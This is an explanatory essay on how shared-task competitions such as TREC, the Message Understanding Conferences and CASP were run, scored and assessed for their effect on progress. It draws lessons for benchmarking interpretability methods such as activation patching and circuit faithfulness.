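# What decades of shared-task competitions suggest about benchmarking interpretability methods

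## Shared tasks, and what it means to test an interpretability method

In a shared task, many research groups attempt the same problem on the same data, and one organiser scores them all the same way. Researchers in speech recognition, text search, protein structure and language processing have worked like this for decades. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, has only recently begun to. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a common benchmark for the field, observed that researchers often compared new methods with older ones through ad hoc evaluations, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method is better or the test happened to favour it.

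The older fields once had the same problem and used shared tasks to address it. Whether shared tasks would also help interpretability depends on how these competitions work and on which outputs of an interpretability method can be scored.

### The parts of a shared task

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, has all the parts of a shared task. *TREC*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a typical cycle. Organisers hand out a large set of documents and a set of "topics", which are statements of what a searcher wants to know. Each group uses its own search system to rank the documents for each topic and sends the rankings to NIST by a deadline. Human judges then read a portion of the returned documents and decide which are relevant, and NIST computes the scores from their decisions. Finally,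 the participants meet to discuss their findings, argue about methodology and plan the next round.

Common data and an agreed score make the results of a shared task comparable. Hiding the answers prevents groups from tuning their systems to them, and in TREC the answers do not exist until the systems have run. The deadline limits how many attempts a group gets. Outsiders tend to forget the workshop, where losing groups can learn from the winners' talks what to try next year, which they could not learn from the ranking alone.

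A campaign is a shared task that the same organisers repeat over the years. Examples include TREC and CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years since 1994, CASP has asked groups to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins before the laboratories that measured them publish the results. Language processing has had many campaigns. The Message Understanding Conferences tested systems that pull facts out of text, SENSEVAL tested whether a program could pick the right sense of an ambiguous word, and NIST ran a long series on machine translation.

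### Where the method came from

*Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the engineer who led speech recognition research at IBM, traces the practice to a funding crisis. John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a committee of the National Academy of Sciences whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation research. In 1969 he attacked speech recognition in a published letter, accusing its researchers of living on glamour and deceit. He also complained that they built elaborate systems that did little or failed obscurely, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failure: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Pierce thought that engineers should wait until the science of language was ready for them. Most American groups retreated to very small problems or left the field.

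After Jelinek took over IBM's speech group in 1972, the group compared algorithms by a fixed numerical measure on stable sets of training and test data, so it could tell whether each change to a system lowered the error. In Liberman's account, this turned Pierce's "experience" into an experiment without any prior theory of language. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at the US military research agency DARPA in 1986, made the idea a contest between institutions, with the same data and automatic score for every site that DARPA paid. This arrangement became known as the common task method, or common task framework. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls visiting DARPA in 1987 to ask for a large American text corpus, a request that led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which still distributes such material.

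DARPA's first aim was to reassure sceptics. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) even claims that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Many researchers disliked the method, and some complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Liberman credits it with three benefits that showed only later: newcomers needed few resources to enter, the groups came to share goals, and steady small gains gave funders a reason to keep paying for decades without a breakthrough. An admiring tribute is weak evidence that the method caused the progress, but better evidence that it was meant to let people who had stopped believing the field's claims check them.

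Over time, evaluation stopped being tied to scheduled contests. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe how researchers who had once received results about twice a year came to run their own evaluations every hour. By then they were using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and score that anyone can use at any time. Many benchmarks add a leaderboard, a public ranking of submissions, and some keep a private test set that only the organisers can score against.

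The difference between a campaign and a static benchmark matters for much of the evidence on whether competitions help. A campaign usually uses new test data each round, so tuning to last year's test helps less. But scores from different years are not directly comparable, because the test has changed along with the systems. A static benchmark gives instant feedback and scores that can be compared over time, and it lets researchers make thousands of attempts at the same test. The two overlap, since TREC publishes its document sets and relevance judgements after each round, and researchers keep using them as benchmarks.

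### What an interpretability method produces

A person can judge a search engine's ranked list of results by looking at it. An interpretability method instead produces a claim about the inside of a model, and judging that claim needs more explanation.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Layers then revise these lists in turn, and the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term activation for the list that the model holds at one layer and one token position. Anyone who has the model's files can print every activation it computes, but the numbers come without labels.

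A single neuron, one entry in such a list, occasionally responds to one recognisable thing, but more often it responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers looking for meaning in activations have therefore moved to a broader unit, the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that meets two conditions. Its strength must predict the presence of some concept, and changing its strength must change the model's behaviour with respect to that concept.

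The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular tool for finding features. It is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to re-express each activation as a combination of many candidate features, with only a few active at once. Researchers hope that each candidate will match one concept. According to *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), the decomposition is approximate, and if two training runs find the same features, that does not show that the model uses them.

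A proposed circuit is a claim about how parts of a model work together. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components or features, its edges are the routes by which information passes between them, and together they contribute to a particular behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A proposed circuit for this behaviour would list the components that detect the repeated name and those that copy the other name to the output, and leave out the rest of the network.

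Methods also produce descriptions in words, such as "this feature responds to praise". A common check is to give the description to a person or another language model and ask which new texts will activate the feature. A good description should make these predictions accurate, but a description can pass this check without explaining what the model does with the feature.

### Testing a claim by swapping activations

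Reading activations shows what information is present at some point in the model, but not whether the model uses it. The standard intervention for testing this is activation patching.

Lincroft and colleagues use an example with two prompts and three runs. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model answers "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. Given "The Colosseum is in", it answers "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that single activation carried enough information to decide the city. When they tried this on a large open model, copying the activation at the word "Tower" from layer 20 changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". When they had translated the same activation into its nearest words, the top result was "France",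 with "Paris" only third, so the two methods gave somewhat different results.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation in the Colosseum prompt carries many facts at once: that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting the activation disturbs all of them, whereas swapping in a value from a near-identical prompt disturbs only what differs between the two prompts. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what the test measures. With an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source, the same procedure would locate where the model represents the language of the text, and would not test the landmark, which is the same in both prompts.

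The test for a circuit turns this around. The researcher overwrites everything outside the proposed circuit with values from the other prompt and checks that the answer stays put. A faithfulness score expresses how well it does. In the version that Mueller and colleagues adopt,

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative, and "nothing" means that every component has been overwritten. To take invented numbers, suppose the intact model prefers Rome to Paris by 4 points, prefers Paris by 4 when every component carries Eiffel Tower values, and prefers Rome by 2 when only the circuit keeps its own. The faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference.

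These experiments can refute an explanation, but their results need careful reading. A patch can leave the answer unchanged even when the patched component matters. Lincroft and colleagues tell their readers that an unchanged answer means the relevant information lay elsewhere, which is a fair first lesson but not always true. Heimersheim and Nanda work through a case in which an output needs two components together. Restoring only one does nothing, because the other still holds the wrong value, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If either of two components is enough to produce "Rome", disrupting one leaves the answer intact even though both take part. This happens in real models. When researchers disable certain components, others that are normally inactive compensate, in one study for about 70%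 of the lost effect. A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

### No answer key

CASP can hold its contest because proteins have structures that laboratories can measure. The predictors do not know the structure, but someone else does or soon will, and the measurement does not depend on the prediction methods being tested. TREC's standard is less objective because relevance is a matter of judgement, but a person with a question is a reasonable authority on whether a document helps to answer it.

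In interpretability, there is usually no written record of the mechanism that training produced and no instrument that can measure it. Barez and colleagues explain that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Researchers can observe a network more completely than any biologist can observe a cell, and can repeat interventions as often as they like, but they have no list of correct features or circuits to mark a submission against. Mueller and colleagues note that if they knew the true circuit, they could compute precision (the share of proposed connections that are right) and recall (the share of right connections that the method found). For ordinary models, they had to use faithfulness instead.

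The problem may be worse than a missing answer key, because there may be no single correct answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, a model's tendency to decline certain requests. Researchers have found a direction in activation space that they can use to steer a model towards or away from refusing. That direction is a feature by the survey's definition, but other structures may also represent refusal, and the direction may capture only part of it, so two groups could submit different explanations and both pass.

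Organisers can work around the lack of an answer key in a few ways, all with known drawbacks. They can score how well an explanation reproduces the model's output, but according to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), matching the output does not guarantee that the explanation reflects the process behind it. They can use explanations published by human experts as the key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which examines AI systems that automate interpretability research, reports that these explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and that a system may score well because it memorised the published analysis. Organisers can also build a model around a known mechanism, but an artificial model may lack whatever makes real ones hard to understand.

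Every interpretability score is therefore a proxy to some degree. A score's validity is how far it supports the conclusion people draw from it, in this case that a method reveals how a model works. Other fields have validity problems too. For example, success on TREC's abstract ranking task is necessary but not sufficient for a useful search engine. But users eventually notice when a search engine fails, while a wrong explanation of a neural network can go unnoticed for a long time.

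Deciding whether interpretability should copy the older fields requires answering three questions about their record. The first is whether shared tasks made these fields advance faster than they otherwise would have. The evidence can only be indirect, because no field ran both with and without a competition. The second is whether shared tasks reduce diversity. A common score may draw every group to the same method, which would be harmful in a young field that does not yet know which of its approaches is right. The third is whether shared tasks lead to overfitting. When groups choose their methods by repeated feedback from one test set, scores can rise for reasons that do not hold on fresh data, an effect known as adaptive overfitting. Testing on fresh data exposes that error, but it does not expose a method that has been tuned to a stand-in score, because such a method will score just as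 well on the new examples and be just as wrong about the model.

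## The long record of text retrieval and language evaluations

Text retrieval has unusually good evidence on whether a field improved during its shared task. One group of TREC participants kept working copies of its old search engines and later ran its 1992 and 1998 engines on the same test. Most campaigns leave only a list of winning scores from tests that kept changing. Retrieval researchers have also given economists dollar estimates of what TREC was worth to them. The reruns are much stronger evidence than these estimates, but they show only that search engines improved while TREC was running.

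### How TREC scores a search engine

Cyril Cleverdon, a British librarian, built the first collection for testing search systems in the 1960s. According to NIST's *Seek and You Will (Probably) Find*, it held 1,400 abstracts of journal articles and 225 questions, and graduate students marked which abstracts answered each question. Later collections stayed small too, because a person had to check every document against every question. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, put the largest collection in common use before TREC at about 12,000 documents. The first TREC, in 1992, used about 750,000.

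Small collections had slowed commercial adoption of the field's methods. Gerard Salton of Cornell University had been developing statistical search methods since 1961, and in the late 1980s he lobbied DIALOG, a company that sold online searches, to adopt some of them. DIALOG hesitated because nobody had tried the methods on a large collection, so it could not tell whether better results would justify the cost of installing them.

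Each TREC topic states what counts as a relevant document. For one early topic, a document was relevant if it discussed government assistance to the aircraft maker Airbus, or a trade dispute with an American manufacturer over the subsidies. Each group turns the topic into a query in its own way. The judges who later assess the results are mostly retired intelligence analysts.

Nobody can read 750,000 documents for each of 50 topics, so NIST uses a shortcut called pooling. Two British researchers proposed it in 1975 but could not get the money to try it. NIST merges the top 100 documents from each submitted ranking into a pool. The judge reads only the pool, and every document outside it counts as irrelevant. Voorhees and Harman report in *The Text REtrieval Conferences (TRECs)* that the pools average about 1,500 documents per topic, or one in 500 for a collection of 750,000.

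That last rule could unfairly lower the score of a new kind of search engine that finds good documents no earlier engine had put in the pool. Zobel, a researcher in Melbourne, tested how much this matters. For each submission, he removed the relevant documents that only it had found, then rescored it as if it had never contributed to the pool. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, report that on the 1996 collection, a submission's own finds had raised its score by 0.5% on average and by 3.5% at most. On the 1994 collection, the average was 2.2%. Judges also disagree about relevance, but when NIST had several people judge the same topics independently, the comparison between engines stayed stable whichever set of judgements was used.

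Pooling works only if the groups search in different ways, since judges never see a document that every engine misses. NIST notes that no single organisation could have built as good a collection, because it would have lacked that variety. Pooling also fails when the pool is shallow for the size of the collection. In 2005, documents of one type crowded the rest out of the pool, and the finished judgements were biased against engines that favoured the less popular type.

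The usual score is average precision. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Average precision takes the precision at every rank where a relevant document appears, adds these values up, and divides by R, the number of relevant documents that the judges found for the topic:

average precision = (sum of the precision at each relevant document's rank) / R

Suppose a topic has three relevant documents and an engine places them at ranks 1, 3 and 6. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 3 and 3/6 at rank 6, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.72. An engine that placed the same documents at ranks 4, 5 and 6 would score only 0.38, because a user would have to read past three irrelevant results first. A relevant document that the engine never returns adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the denominator. If the topic had a fourth relevant document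 and the first engine missed it, that engine's score would drop to 0.54. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all topics, weighted equally.

### Old search engines on one test

TREC's test changes every year, so its raw scores can fall even while search engines improve. The first two rounds used long topics with lists of related concepts, which gave search engines many words to match. Participants thought this unrealistic, and by the fourth round the organisers had cut each topic to one sentence. Scores fell in the later rounds. Voorhees and Harman attribute this to harder topics and possibly to groups spreading their effort over too many tasks.

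Researchers at Cornell got around this with SMART, the search engine Salton had started. They had entered it in every round and kept each version, so they could run all seven versions on all seven yearly tests. On every test, the 1998 version scored markedly higher than the 1992 version. Voorhees and Harman conclude that effectiveness had about doubled. An engine that found three good documents in its top ten in 1992 would now probably find six for the same search.

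An earlier paper from the same group, *Using Query Zoning and Correlation Within SMART* (Buckley, Singhal and Mitra, 1996), described their entry for the fifth TREC. Rowe and colleagues report that, in this work, the group tested each year's improvements on the original 1992 collection and found that most systems had improved significantly, with SMART gaining 20 to 25% a year on average.

The two results are consistent only if progress slowed. Four yearly gains of 20 to 25%, from the first TREC to the fifth, compound to a factor of between 2.1 and 2.4. But the version from two years later was only about twice as good as the first, and *TREC* gives the same rough doubling after an eighth round. "About twice" is imprecise, and the two analyses may have averaged over different tests, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Still, SMART seems to have made most of its gains in the first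 four or five years and then levelled off.

The later versions may have done better on the 1992 test because their developers had studied it for years, which could inflate the yearly rate that Rowe and colleagues tie to the 1992 collection. But this does not explain the doubling, because the 1998 version also beat the 1992 version on the 1998 topics, which neither version's developers had seen. Pooling cannot explain it either, because a version absent from a pool loses at most a few per cent by Zobel's measure.

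A more serious limitation is that this evidence comes from a single engine, SMART. Its scores tracked those of the other entrants each year, so it was probably typical of the engines in the contest. But the result does not extend to all the work researchers published using TREC's collections outside the contest, where reported gains often did not accumulate, as a later section describes.

The Message Understanding Conferences show how hard it is to compare results across years when nobody reruns old systems. As Rowe and colleagues describe, groups built their systems on sample messages, then received new messages shortly before the conference and had to process them without changing their systems. The organisers marked the output against a hand-prepared answer key. The central task was to fill in a form about an event, such as who attacked whom, where and with what. In the organisers' published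 results, the best English score, which combines precision and recall, was roughly 56% in 1992, 53% in 1993, 57% in 1995 and 51% in 1998.

Scores on the central task plateaued for six years, but they don't show on their own whether the systems improved, because the task also changed. Its subject moved from terrorist attacks to business joint ventures, then to changes of management, then to rocket launches, and each new subject needed a new form. The systems may have stood still, or they may have improved about as fast as the task got harder. The evaluations could record success when it occurred. On a narrower task that the conferences added in 1995, picking out the names of people, places and organisations, the best system scored about 96% in the first year.

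Some organisers now plan for this problem. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025* reports that TREC's video search task gave participants new queries each year from 2022, along with a fixed set for measuring progress up to 2025. This takes less work than preserving old software, but a fixed set is reliable only while participants cannot tune their systems to its answers.

### What researchers said TREC was worth

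In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to estimate the economic return on TREC. Rowe and colleagues, who did the work, compared the actual history with an imagined one in which no public agency supported TREC or anything like it. Their interviews suggested that another agency might eventually have started a similar programme, but they left that possibility out because nobody was publicly discussing one in the early 1990s. This choice favours TREC, since a five-year delay would have harmed the field much less than never having such a programme.

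The team first asked researchers how much money TREC had saved them. This failed because many could not say what they would have done without TREC, and some thought their research or even their company would not have existed. The team then used contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people directly what something is worth to them. Environmental economists use it to put a price on things nobody buys, such as clean air.

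The survey did this through a bidding game. A respondent saw a sum and had to say whether TREC had contributed at least that much value to the organisation's research. After a "yes" the sum went up, and after a "no" it went down. The survey calculated each sum as

Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

where M is a yearly fee for a data consortium (about $20,000 for universities and $200,000 for companies), N the number of search researchers in the organisation, R the share of them whose work the respondent knew, V the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000), P a percentage that rose or fell with the answers, and X the number of years of using TREC. P started at 50%.

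For a hypothetical company with four search researchers, all known to the respondent, and ten years of use, the first question would be whether TREC had been worth at least $4.9 million. Even if P were zero, the opening amount would be $2 million, and only a respondent who refused it could freely name a lower one. Economists know that the opening bid in such a game influences people's final answers, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this. They thought that the better designs needed more respondents than they could count on.

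The survey went out through the mailing lists of TREC and of the main professional society for retrieval research. It drew 404 responses, and the analysis used the 93 from people who said they worked for American organisations. Of these, 61 worked at universities and 28 at companies. Ninety-one of the 93 had used TREC's test collections, and 85% of those users called the collections very important to their research. Of the people who had attended TREC's workshops, 55% called the workshops very important. The authors admit that the sample was somewhat biased, because many people probably responded because they had benefited from TREC.

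Respondents reported $105 million of benefits from TREC between 1992 and 2009. Rowe and colleagues raised this to $153 million by assuming that organisations that had not responded gained as much per research dollar as those that had. TREC cost about $29 million to run. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefits were $3.35 per dollar of cost using the reported figure and $5.07 using the extrapolated one.

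About $90 million of the reported $105 million in benefits came from the private sector, so the ratio depends mostly on the answers of at most 28 people. The study counted participants' registration fees and travel as costs but not their working time, on the grounds that they would have spent it on research anyway. That is reasonable for a budget, but to judge whether a shared task speeds up a field, one would need to know what those researchers would have achieved with the same time.

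The benefits also measure savings in the cost of research rather than progress. In follow-up interviews, people at companies typically said they had estimated what it would have cost to reach the same quality on the same schedule without TREC. Academics mostly estimated the labour they would have wasted on poor data and on ideas others had already tried. A field could save a great deal in this way and still move no faster, or move in the wrong direction.

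To measure progress itself, Rowe and colleagues asked respondents to imagine using a 2009 search engine on the web of 1999, with a 1999 computer, and estimate how much faster they would find what they needed. The average answer was 215% faster, and respondents credited TREC with an average of 32% of the improvement. From these answers, Rowe and colleagues calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching over the decade. That total applies the full ten-year improvement to every hour of searching since 1999, including the years before most of the improvement had happened. They call the percentages highly subjective and left them out of the ratio.

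Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, gave the study team a reason to doubt the 32%. He admired TREC and had written that it "revitalized research on information retrieval", but he told the team that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its collections did not keep up with the size of those web companies used. The survey question covered 1999 to 2009, so respondents gave TREC a third of the credit for a decade that fell mostly in the period when Varian thought it mattered less.

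Most of these cautions were dropped when the headline number was repeated. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*, the text of a 2016 speech, states simply that every dollar invested in TREC created $3 to $5 of benefits for researchers. The survey is good evidence that TREC's users valued it highly, but much weaker evidence for any particular sum.

### Did TREC cause the improvement?

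The argument that TREC caused progress in retrieval rests on what changed after it began in 1992. Rowe and colleagues describe 1970 to 1990 as a period of little progress, which they blame largely on the lack of large shared collections. TREC supplied one, and the effectiveness of the best-documented engine then doubled within a few years. TREC also removed a specific reason search companies had for ignoring academic methods.

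City University in London did very poorly at the first TREC because its formula for weighting words ignored both the length of a document and how often a word occurred in it. The group tried many new formulas over the next two rounds, and one of them, BM25, is still a standard baseline. Varian told the study team that Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, built the Inktomi search engine on a formula that William Cooper had published at TREC. Colleagues had directed Brewer to the formula around 1994, when he was looking for retrieval techniques.

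Over the same period, computers also became faster, storage became cheaper, and the web created a huge commercial demand for search. DARPA had started funding retrieval research in 1989 through its TIPSTER programme, and TREC grew out of that programme's need for a test, so the funding and a way to measure the research arrived together. The slowdown after the mid-1990s suggests that running the contest every year does not by itself sustain improvement.

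TREC probably sped up retrieval research in the 1990s, mainly by providing a collection that no single group could afford and a measure that rival groups accepted. Nobody has a credible estimate of the speedup. Interpretability researchers have plenty of openly available models to study, but no answer key. If the collections mattered most in retrieval, as the survey respondents thought, then an interpretability competition that supplied only models and a leaderboard would leave out the most useful part.

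### How participants behave

Rowe and colleagues also praise TREC for getting researchers to discuss where their systems failed, which they say is uncommon in academic circles. NIST helped by favouring no particular search technology and by telling participants not to advertise themselves as the best at TREC. Most shared tasks in language processing have no standing organiser like NIST. Researchers set them up around conferences instead. There were more than a hundred between 2014 and 2016, and 67 at three major conferences in 2020.

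*Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of this community from April to June 2017. It analyses answers from 167 people, of whom 138 had taken part in a shared task to some degree and 65 had organised one. Respondents used a four-point scale labelled only at the ends, with terms such as "never" and "always", so the percentages below count everyone who chose either of the two points on one half of the scale.

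About whether they tended to report positive rather than negative results, 70% of survey respondents leaned towards yes. Some said that negative results make a paper harder to publish, while others objected that a shared task should be the ideal place to report them. Some participants had also withdrawn before the end. The five who explained why in the survey gave mostly practical reasons, such as unexpected workload and data that were hard to obtain, but Parra Escartín and colleagues suspect that fear of a low ranking also drives people out. Selective reporting and withdrawal both hide which approaches do not work, which is the information that made TREC's workshop valuable to the losing groups.

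Responses about secrecy were less clear-cut. When asked whether teams share enough about their systems, 79% of respondents chose one of the two middle answers, and many added that it depends on the task. Some described industry and government teams as more opaque, possibly for legal reasons, and some blamed page limits as short as four pages. But 64% perceived a lack of replicability in some shared tasks. If other groups cannot rebuild a winning system, they do not learn what made it work.

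Two-thirds of respondents said they tended to tune their systems to the evaluation metric rather than to real use, and 40% said they always did. Several defended this in their comments, saying that they had entered to do well and were ranked by the metric. In machine translation, many researchers tuned their systems to BLEU, an automatic score, despite long-standing criticism that it is a misleading guide to translation quality. This is a sensible response to a contest's incentives, and organisers should expect it. In interpretability, every score is a proxy, so entrants will optimise the proxy.

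About 60% of respondents leaned towards allowing organisers to enter their own competition and 40% leaned against, and 43 people explained their answers. Opponents said that organisers know too much about the data, and that they should publish a baseline score but leave any other system of their own out of the ranking. Supporters worried that a ban would discourage people from organising, since the experts who can build a test often have a system to try on it. Many on both sides wanted at least disclosure. Respondents' experience varied widely on whether organisers had made clear if they could compete. Two-thirds leaned towards saying that nobody had made clear whether annotators, who may know the answers even better, could compete, although many commented that they were unsure.

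The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and social media, so the sample may not be representative. The survey also predates the spread of code-sharing requirements at major conferences, which Parra Escartín and colleagues think has reduced some of the secrecy. It records what people said about their habits and doesn't measure whether tasks with better rules produced better science. But people seldom overreport hiding their failures, so the 70% figure is more likely too low than too high.

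### TREC in 2025 and 2026

TREC is still running. Soboroff and Awad count 73 groups from 23 countries in the 2025 round, spread over ten separate tasks, called tracks. Participation peaked at 121 groups in 2011 and fell to 46 by 2023 before rising again. The most popular track in 2025, with 23 groups, was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents found by a search and cites them sentence by sentence.

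Scoring answers that cite documents takes much more human work than judging a list of documents. A judge first decides which documents are relevant and lists the facts or questions that a good answer should cover, known as nuggets. For each sentence of a system's answer, the judge then checks whether the cited document is relevant and supports the sentence. Only sentences that pass can earn credit for a nugget. The method has known limitations, since it does not check whether a supported sentence is true, and shuffling an answer's sentences would not change its score.

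Losing the ability to reuse judgements is a bigger problem. A judgement made about a document in 1992 still holds when a new engine returns that document thirty years later, which made Cornell's reruns possible. A newly written answer has not been judged before, so Soboroff and Awad say that current methods do not create reusable collections and call this a barrier to research. Interpretability methods that describe a model's features in words have the same difficulty, because each new description needs a new judgement.

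To make judging cheaper, TREC added an AutoJudge track for 2026, in which participants submit AI judges instead of search systems. The AI judges score anonymised entries from other tracks, and the organisers compare those scores with human assessments. Entries were due on 30 September, before the human assessments became available, so the track tests scoring methods against answers their developers could not see. Human judging remains scarce. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) tells would-be organisers that the agency tries to support manual assessment for as many tracks as possible but cannot predict its resources that far ahead.

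## Blind prediction of protein structures

Unlike TREC, CASP does not depend on paid judges, because laboratories supply its answers. The most famous success in any shared task came at CASP in 2020, when AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicted most of that year's structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. CASP established within months that the advance was real, but it is harder to say whether the previous quarter of a century of competition had helped to produce it.

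### How a round works

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids determines the shape, and biologists need the shape to work out what the protein does. They can read the order cheaply, but measuring the shape is slow and sometimes fails, whether they scatter X-rays off a crystal of the protein, image frozen samples in an electron microscope or use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Researchers have therefore tried for half a century to compute the shape from the order.

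By the early 1990s, some researchers who predicted protein structures were reporting rapid progress. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that the new methods performed much worse in real use. Some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, and several colleagues started CASP in 1994 to rule this out.

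*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes how CASP works. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not released. They send out each amino acid sequence, and research groups usually have three weeks to return a predicted structure. Automatic servers, which run without human help, have 72 hours. When the measured structures arrive, the organisers give them to independent assessors along with the predictions. The assessors see only group numbers, so they do not know whose work they are judging. A conference follows, then a journal issue, and CASP makes every prediction public. The process repeats every two years with new proteins.

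Some of the rules address conflicts of interest and secrecy, which the survey of language-processing tasks also raised. The rules on the organisers' site for the latest round (CASP, 2026) bar assessors from entering the parts they judge. Groups must submit a description of their method, or the assessors ignore them and they can't give a talk at the conference. Invitations to speak go to groups with interesting methods as well as to the most accurate ones.

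The procedure depends on a steady supply of unpublished structures. Laboratories that contribute a protein must keep its structure out of papers, preprints and conference materials until the predictions are in, and CASP offers them co-authorship in return. In its call for proteins for the 2026 round, CASP counts 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds, or about 80 per round, which is a tiny test set by the standards of machine learning benchmarks.

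### Scoring a predicted shape

Since 1998 CASP's main score has been GDT_TS, the global distance test total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one, trying repeatedly for a good fit. It then measures how far each amino acid in the prediction lies from its true position, using one carbon atom to mark the place of each. The score is the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

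Here P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. If a prediction places 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 92% within 4 and 98% within 8, its score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 98) / 4, or 82.5.

The older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares each error before averaging, so a few large errors can dominate it. Suppose a prediction places 90 of 100 amino acids perfectly but the last ten are 30 ångströms out of position. With the correct parts lined up, the deviation is about 9.5 ångströms, the same as if every amino acid were 9.5 ångströms off. The first prediction scores 90 on GDT_TS and the second far less, which matches how a biologist would judge them.

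Lupas and colleagues offer a rough guide to the scale. A score around 20 is close to random. Around 50 the overall fold is right, around 70 most local detail is right too, and above 95 the prediction is as good as a structure built from experimental data. Experiments also have errors, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider predictions competitive with them at about 90.

### Accuracy on hard targets from 1994 to 2020

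For most of CASP's history, a target's difficulty depended on whether it had a detectable relative of known structure. Proteins that share an ancestor keep much the same fold even after their sequences have drifted far apart, so a predictor can use a relative's measured structure as a template. The hard targets are the ones without such a relative.

In the first round, in 1994, the predictions for hard targets were essentially random. Even with a template, groups struggled to produce anything closer to the target than the template was, and adjusting the result with physics-based energy calculations seemed to make it worse. The organisers wrote, "Plenty went wrong with these predictions," and considered this the main value of the exercise. The second round went a little better.

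Lupas and colleagues attribute most of the gains between 1998 and 2002 to better search tools, which made some difficult targets manageable by finding more distantly related proteins. Methods based on the physics of the chain had impressive successes on small proteins but did not scale to larger ones. After 2002, overall progress largely stopped until 2016, even though CASP had everything its admirers recommend, including fresh targets, blind assessment, a stable score and a conference where people discussed their methods. In 2016, the best predictions for hard targets still scored only around 40, too low for the fold to be reliably right.

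The idea that ended the plateau had been around since the first rounds. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein have to fit together, so when one mutates during evolution, the other often changes too. A researcher can line up the sequences of many related proteins, find pairs of positions that change together, and guess that those positions are in contact. With enough correct contacts, the researcher can determine the fold.

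For years, predicting which positions touch from which ones change together worked badly, because positions can also change together without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to vary together. Early methods examined each pair separately, so they could not distinguish these indirect correlations from direct contacts. From about 2010, direct coupling analysis fitted all the pairs at once and kept the correlations that the other pairs did not explain. In 2017, researchers showed that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could predict contacts well from fewer sequences and could also estimate distances.

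Several leading groups used such networks in 2018, and the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. DeepMind entered for the first time that year and took the top rank. Its program, AlphaFold, predicted a range of likely distances for each pair of amino acids, turned these into an energy function for that protein, and adjusted the chain to minimize the energy. AlphaFold's lead was larger than usual for CASP, but it produced the best prediction for only about a third of the targets, and Lupas and colleagues call its performance more incremental than transformational.

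For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind replaced the separate stages with a single network trained from sequence to finished structure, so training improved the structure itself rather than an intermediate quantity. AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS in 2020 was 92.4. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the trend line for that year's best predictions ran from about 95 on the easiest targets to about 85 on the hardest, and another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of the 96 units the assessors scored.

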